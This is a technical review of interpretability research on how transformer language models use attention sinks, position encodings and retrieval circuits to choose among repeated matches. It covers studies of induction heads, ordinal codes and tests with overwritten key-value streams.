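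Barbero and colleagues propose that attention sinks serve a broader purpose, which is to limit how much information mixes between tokens. Every attention layer mixes some, and in a deep network or a long text, too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. They bound one token's influence on another by a sum over all paths between them through the layers, where each path contributes the product of its attention weights. Attention to a sink makes these products small. If a head in each layer gives 80% of its attention to position 0, a path that passes through other tokens in three successive layers contributes at most $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Position 0 suits this role because no later token can change its vector.

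If this account is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads giving BOS more than 80% of their attention was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. These models differ in more than size, so the experiment on text length is better evidence. Small models trained on the same number of tokens reached similar losses, but they had almost no sinks when the training sequences were 128 tokens long and many more when the sequences were longer.

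In a third test, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as *greatest* to *best*, and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they left out the BOS token. This result is harder to interpret because a model that relies on BOS works poorly without it, as their training runs show. The spread may come from general disruption as well as from the missing sink.

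Neither account depends on an absolute encoding. Ran-Milo's network has no position encoding, and an entry in the input vector identifies BOS. His theorem requires a token with constant content that the head can use as a default. In a causal model, the first token is the natural choice because every later token can attend to it.

### What absolute encodings contribute

Absolute and relative encodings give different results on text that repeats a single word. Gu and colleagues found that on such text GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, still had sinks in 62% of its heads, down from 77% on ordinary text, while the share fell to zero in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Fu and colleagues saw the same contrast between GPT-2 and Llama 2, and the sink also disappeared in BLOOM, an open model with ALiBi.

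This happens because a relative encoding gives all copies of the token identical vectors, as Luo and colleagues proved. If one copy has the huge vector of a sink, they all do, and the attention spreads among them. GPT-2's position vectors keep the copies distinct. OpenAI's gpt-oss also kept its sink in Fu's test. The model adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, so the weights on the tokens no longer sum to one and the copies' vectors can differ.

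An absolute encoding therefore lets a head attend to index 0 even when nothing in the text distinguishes the first token. In GPT-2, the position vector marks the first token as the target. Absolute encodings don't explain fixation on the first token in general, because models with RoPE, with ALiBi and with no encoding also develop it, and the softmax makes it useful in those models too. Retraining GPT-2 with RoPE would probably change how its heads recognize the first token, and perhaps how many of them attend to it, but some still would.

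## Retrieval circuits: which copy is read

A retrieval circuit must find the tokens that match its query and, when there are several, select among them. Different heads can perform these two steps, so the head that copies the answer isn't always the one that selects the match.

In the lamp example, *lamp red , lamp blue , lamp green , lamp*, a BOS token comes first and the colors are at positions 2, 5 and 8. The table shows which color each of six simple rules would select, first in that text and then in three versions with three extra tokens each.

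| Rule | Original text | Filler after BOS | Filler before the last *lamp* | *lamp white ,* after BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average all matches | no preference | no preference | no preference | no preference |
| First match | *red* | *red* | *red* | *white* |
| Latest match | *green* | *green* | *green* | *green* |
| Second match | *blue* | *blue* | *blue* | *red* |
| Index 5 | *blue* | *red* | *blue* | *red* |
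| Five tokens back | *blue* | *blue* | *green* | *blue* |

Three of the rules select *blue* in the original text, so that text alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Across all four texts, each rule gives a different pattern.

### A slight preference for the latest match

In *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, Farrell ran a similar test on a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no feed-forward networks. Each sequence had 13 tokens: a BOS token, a random token, the pair *A B*, later the pair *A C*, and finally *A* alone. The first pair stayed at positions 2 and 3. The second moved step by step from positions 4 and 5 to 10 and 11, with random tokens filling the gaps. Farrell averaged the results over 2,000 samples for each arrangement.

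When the second *A* was at positions 4 to 7, the model gave *B* and *C* about the same probability. From position 8 on, *C* became clearly more probable, while the probability of *B* hardly changed. The induction head's attention to *C* also grew as the second pair moved closer to the end.

The head still favored recent tokens in random sequences after Farrell removed the position vectors, which would be the obvious cause. The trend also remained when only one of the eight first-layer heads was active. Farrell's tentative explanation is that most first-layer heads average over all the tokens they can attend to, and an average of unrelated vectors gets shorter as their number grows. If the vectors are independent, the average's typical length is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so an average of 50 vectors is about a fifth as long as an average of two. The second layer's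 keys contain these averages, so they change with position even without a position table.

The shrinkage alone doesn't explain why the bias favors recent tokens. Recent tokens' scores rise only if the averages were lowering them, and the post doesn't test whether they were. If the explanation is right, the preference for the latest match is a by-product of the causal mask rather than a rule the model learned.

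Induction heads in larger models show a similarly weak slope. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained models with GPT-2's architecture and gave them the 500 most frequent tokens in random order, twice in a row. In the small model trained on Wikipedia articles, the scores of heads that behaved like induction heads rose by an average of 0.0029 per token toward the more recent tokens. If these are the scores that enter the softmax, two equal matches three tokens apart would split the attention 50.2% to 49.8%, and two that are 300 tokens apart would split it about 70% to 30%. For models trained on larger sets of web text, the curves were often too irregular to fit a slope.

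Mistry and colleagues also multiplied the position vectors by factors between 0 and 2 during training. Larger factors produced stronger induction heads, while perplexity stayed between 19.7 and 19.8. The position table therefore helps these heads form, but a model can predict text about as well without it.

### When the first copy is at position 0

The same two-layer model can miss a match altogether. In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell reports that when *A B* appeared at positions 1 and 2, after a BOS token, the model gave *B* an average probability of 0.055 after the next *A*. When the sequence started with *A* at position 0, the probability fell to 0.0000072, about 7,600 times lower.

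The previous-token head may explain the failure. With position vectors alone as input, it can't attend from position 1 to position 0. In normal input it does, because the BOS token's embedding raises the score. Without that token, the vector at *B* may never receive the information that *A* came before it, so the induction head has nothing to match. Farrell thinks this is probably because the model's training texts started with a BOS token, so the model never had to work without one.

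Moving *A* to position 0 also removes the BOS token, so the test changes two things at once. In the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed BOS token, removing it made predictions worse in general. Putting a random token at position 0 and *A* at position 1 would separate the effects of the two changes.

This failure can look like a preference for recent matches. Without a BOS token, the lamp example starts with *lamp* at position 0, and a circuit with this defect wouldn't detect *red* as a match. Even if the circuit averaged all the matches it detected, it would split its attention between *blue* and *green*. An experimenter who compared only *red* with *green* would conclude that the circuit reads the latest match.

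### Finding the first capital letter

GPT-2 small has a circuit that must find a first match. Given *The Cane Knee Lender (*, the model continues with the acronym *CKL*, one letter at a time. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) used 800 invented acronyms to trace this ability to eight heads. When they replaced the output of all other heads with averages, the model did the task as well as before.

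Four of the eight heads attend to a capital letter and copy it. For the second and third letters of the acronym, the letters already written help identify the right word. The first letter is harder because three capitals are candidates and only their order distinguishes them.

To find the source of that order, García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the position vectors of the first and third capitals. The copying heads' attention hardly changed, and other swaps gave similar results. The researchers then swapped the two capitals' attention to the BOS token. Under a causal mask, this attention usually decreases at later positions. In a head that attends evenly, for example, it is 1/3 at the first capital (index 2) and 1/7 at the third (index 6).

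Swapping these weights in the heads where they mattered considerably changed the attention of the strongest copying head. When the experimenters also swapped the position vectors, the prediction for the first letter changed on average from the first word's initial to the third's. They conclude that the copying heads get their position information mainly from the causal mask.

That conclusion holds for capitals four tokens apart. The position table could hardly have contributed much there, since GPT-2 barely needs it to distinguish tokens that close. The table might still matter for two matches 200 tokens apart. It also contributes indirectly through GPT-2's attention sink at index 0, which, with the mask, gives a rough measure of how far along the text a token is.

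### First name or second name

GPT-2 small can also choose between matches by the order in which they were mentioned. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences that mention two names and then repeat one of them, as in *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*. The right continuation is *Mary*, because it occurs only once. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the other in 99.3% of such sentences.

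At the last word, a group of heads attends to the names and copies one of them. Both *Mary* and *John* match, since both are names, so these heads need information about which to avoid. It arrives in three steps:

- At the second *John*, some heads attend to the first *John*, and induction heads attend to the word after it. Both groups detect that the name has occurred before.
- Another group of heads moves this result from the second *John* to the last word.
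- There it enters the queries of the copying heads and lowers their attention to *John*, leaving most of it for *Mary*.

The message contains the repeated name and the position of its first copy. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one of these was correct and the other reversed, and found that the position had the larger effect. They also replaced the output of the heads that detect the repetition. Output with the wrong position reduced the model's preference for *Mary* by at least 88% as much as changing the message in the second step did. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect.

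The position in this message could be a token index or the rank of the name. Neel Nanda, in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, reports an observation by Variengien that supports rank. The message has the same effect when an experimenter inserts it into another sentence whose names are at different indices. The circuit therefore seems to pass on "first name" or "second name". Nanda gives no figures for this result, but notes that such a code needs only two values, while a code for the name itself must distinguish hundreds or thousands.

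A code of this kind is called ordinal. The rank of a match at position $j$ is the number of matches up to and including it:

$$r(j) = \sum_{k \le j} m_k$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the token at $k$ matches and 0 otherwise. Adding $h$ words of filler at the front changes the index from $j$ to $j + h$, but each new term in the sum is 0, so the rank stays the same. A query for "the second name" then still finds the right token, while a query for index 4 finds whatever has moved there. An extra name at the front would change the rank too.

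Unlike the fixed slopes in the theory, this tie-breaking term depends on the sentence. The same weights make the circuit avoid the first name in one sentence and the second name in another.

The circuit works less well when both names occur twice. In one test passage, John and Mary go to a store, Mary has a good day, and the last sentence begins *John gave a bottle of milk to*. Either name could count as the repeated one. GPT-2 preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of such passages. When the middle sentence mentioned *John* instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence itself didn't cause the errors.

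Nanda and Wes Gurnee then spent an afternoon checking whether GPT-2 small also encodes the position of ordinary words in a sequence. Each prompt had a fixed opening of 19 tokens followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. They used a linear classifier to predict each word's place among the seven from the vector after layer 3 at the end of the word. The classifier did better than chance even among words that ended at the same token index. It was much more accurate for the first few words than for the later ones.

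Nanda lists several reasons for caution. The data didn't balance word number against token index, and a word's final token can reveal that the word has only one token, which makes a high word number more likely. The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses the signal.

A simple way of counting would explain why accuracy falls. Suppose that, as Nanda suggests, a head gives a score of 3 to the previous full stop, 1 to each token that starts a word, and blocks everything else. After $r$ words, they receive a share of

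$$\frac{r\,e}{e^3 + r\,e} = \frac{r}{r + e^2}$$

of its attention. The share rises from 12% to 21% between the first word and the second, but only from 73% to 74% between the twentieth and the twenty-first. Such a head counts well near a landmark and poorly far from it.

### Order of mention in long lists

Newer models also use order of mention to retrieve paired items. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one of their examples, the statements that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea appear in that order, followed by a question about what Tim loves.

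To find out what information the model uses, they ran it on a second text, which lists ale for Joe, pie for Ann, jam for Pete and tea for Tim, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the last token from this run into the first run, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. The model's new answer to the first text depends on what that vector contains:

- If it contains the rank of the group, which is the second, the answer is *jam*.
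- If it contains the name *Ann*, the answer is *ale*.
- If it contains a pointer to the item *pie*, the answer is *pie*.

With lists of 20 groups, rank almost completely determined the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle, rank accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from groups close to the indicated one. So the order signal is sharper at the two ends of a list than in the middle.

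Some of this difference would arise in any blurred signal, because the blur can spread to only one side at the end of a list. A bell curve with a standard deviation of two groups gives 20% of the weight to the group it is centered on when that group is in the middle of a long list, and 33% when it is at the end. But when Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted such a curve to one Gemma model, the curve itself was wider in the middle than at either end.

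The other two kinds of information compensate for the blur. Which one the model uses more depends on the causal mask. In *Tim loves tea*, the vector at *tea* can contain the name *Tim*, so a query for *Tim* can find *tea* directly. The vector at *Tim* can't contain *tea*, which comes later, so to answer *Who loves tea?* the model first has to form a pointer to *Tim* and then follow it.

A formula combining the blurred rank, the name and the pointer matched the Gemma model's predictions with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Exact rank alone reached 0.44, below the 0.50 for a uniform guess.

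Filler between the groups made the order signal noisier. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the first half of the list kept almost none of the signal, except at the first group, while the second half kept more. The model's estimate of a rank can get worse as the text gets longer, even though the rank itself doesn't change.

These experiments do not show which of several equally good matches a model reads, because no name or item occurred twice in a list. The two texts in each pair also had the same layout, so a group's rank and its token index nearly coincided.

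### Keys that change their value hundreds of times

Other tests repeat the key many times and ask for the first or latest value. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, used 46 keys, such as *visual art* and *landform*, each with 3 to 400 successive values. They shuffled the updates for different keys together and asked for the latest value of every key. The longest version contained 18,400 key-value pairs.

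In all the models tested, up to May 2025, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. Many medium-sized models reached zero accuracy at 400 updates, while the largest remained fairly accurate. With few updates, wrong answers were mostly values from just before the correct one. As the number of updates grew, wrong answers came from further back, and at the highest update counts many were among the first few values or had never appeared.

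With the stream's length held constant, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy still fell from nearly 100% when the question covered two keys to below 5% when it covered all 46, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Telling a model to forget a key's earlier values improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first value or the latest. With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. Accuracy on the first value was still 96% at 50 values per key, then fell to 73% at 100, 46% at 200 and 25% at 300. Accuracy on the latest value was 3% at 300.

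Each model's score is its accuracy added up over all levels on a logarithmic scale, which gives a perfect model about 188 points. All 39 models scored higher on the first value than on the latest, but the gap varied greatly.

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 141.7 | 57.2 |
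| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

The score of 22.0 for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, is suspicious. A model gets exactly this score if it answers everything correctly with three values per key and nothing correctly with ten or more. It seems unlikely that a model could recall the first of 300 values perfectly but never the latest of ten. Some of these failures may be missing answers, which made up 42.5% of all errors on the latest value.

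Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the causal mask favors early values because every later token can attend to them. The layout could also produce the gap. The stream opens with one pair for each of the 46 keys, so the first values are all together at the start, while the latest values are scattered. If the updates come in random order, finding the last value of every key requires going back about 200 pairs from the end. Wang and Sun found that layout affects accuracy. When they didn't randomize the order of updates, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates and then collapsed.

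In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler layout and found a different kind of error. They repeatedly changed the value of one variable and added unrelated lines to control the length. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, 331 were old values of that variable, and the most recent old value came up more often than expected by chance. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to ignore 64 old values, each of its seven errors was one of the two most recent. These models didn't have a general preference for the first value.

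They didn't reliably select the latest update either. In another test, Guo and colleagues moved a mention of an old preference closer to the question, while the text explicitly called it outdated. Qwen answered with the old value 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, while GPT-4o made no such errors. A recent mention could therefore lead Qwen to choose an old value over the valid update.

Newer models can do the basic task. With 256 old values and short reasoning before the answer, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. The newest models in the study failed only on harder material, such as logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots. When asked about the final state, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when the text stated the final state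 directly. These logs require a model to work out the state step by step, so the errors are weak evidence of how it chooses between copies.

### Why more copies make the latest harder to find

Adding old values can hide the latest one even if no head prefers early tokens. Suppose the latest value scores $\delta$ higher than each of $k$ old values, which all score the same. Its share of the attention they receive together is

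$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + k}$$

With a lead of 3, the latest value's share is 91% against two old values, as in the lamp example, but falls to 24% against 63 old values and 6% against 299. Plotted against the logarithm of $k$, this share follows an S-curve with a nearly straight middle, much like the decline Wang and Sun measured.

If each copy's attention score were 3 lower than the next copy's, the latest copy would keep at least 95% of the attention no matter how many copies came before it. The decline toward zero therefore suggests that the models' scores don't rise steeply and consistently from copy to copy. However, this calculation covers only one head, and real answers depend on many.

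Guo and colleagues found evidence inside open models that the problem is in selecting the right value. When Qwen 2.5 7B answered with an old value, a linear classifier could still read the current value from its final vector, with a mean probability of 84.8%. Across the model's heads, attention to old values, as a share of attention to old and current values combined, was 19.4 percentage points higher in failures than in correct answers, after adjusting for length.

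Another experiment compared failed prompts with successful versions in which the earlier assignments belonged to differently named variables. Replacing the old values' keys in the failed runs with those from the successful runs recovered 49% of the difference in answer scores. Doing the same with the current value's keys made the answer worse. The failure therefore depends on how strongly the old values match the query.

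### What these tests can't show about position encodings

None of the overwritten-key tests compares models that differ only in their position encoding. The Llama and Qwen models use RoPE, while the makers of many closed models haven't disclosed what they use. The models also differ in size, training data and the amount of reasoning they do before answering. A Llama model's preference for the first value shows that this preference can develop without a table of absolute position vectors, but not whether such a table would make it stronger.

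We also can't tell from the answers alone which rule a head uses. In the lamp example, the reply *red* could come from a head that reads the first match, one that reads index 2, or one that averages all the colors before a later layer favors *red*. A better test would be to train small models that differ only in their encoding, as Gu and colleagues did for attention sinks, and give them all the same stream of overwritten keys.

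### How to test a circuit

An experimenter can vary the starting index by putting different amounts of ordinary text between the BOS token and the passage under study. In GPT-2, this is safer than the shift test, which changes only the position numbers. To distinguish a rank from an index, the experimenter can also copy a head's output between two texts in which an item has the same rank but a different index.

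The text should contain at least three copies of the key, each with a different value, because with only two, the second match is also the latest. Each value should occur equally often, since a head that averages its matches will favor the most frequent one. The distance between copies should vary, because a weak slope separates only distant matches.

Repeated keys can also reveal behavior that doesn't appear in ordinary examples. When Wang and colleagues repeated both names, the heads that normally attend to the second *John* also attended to the second *Mary*. Their original sentences never mentioned *Mary* twice, so their account of the circuit didn't cover this case.

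The studied item should never be at position 0. Farrell's recency test avoided this by starting with a BOS token and a random token. In models trained without a BOS token, a few filler words can do the same.
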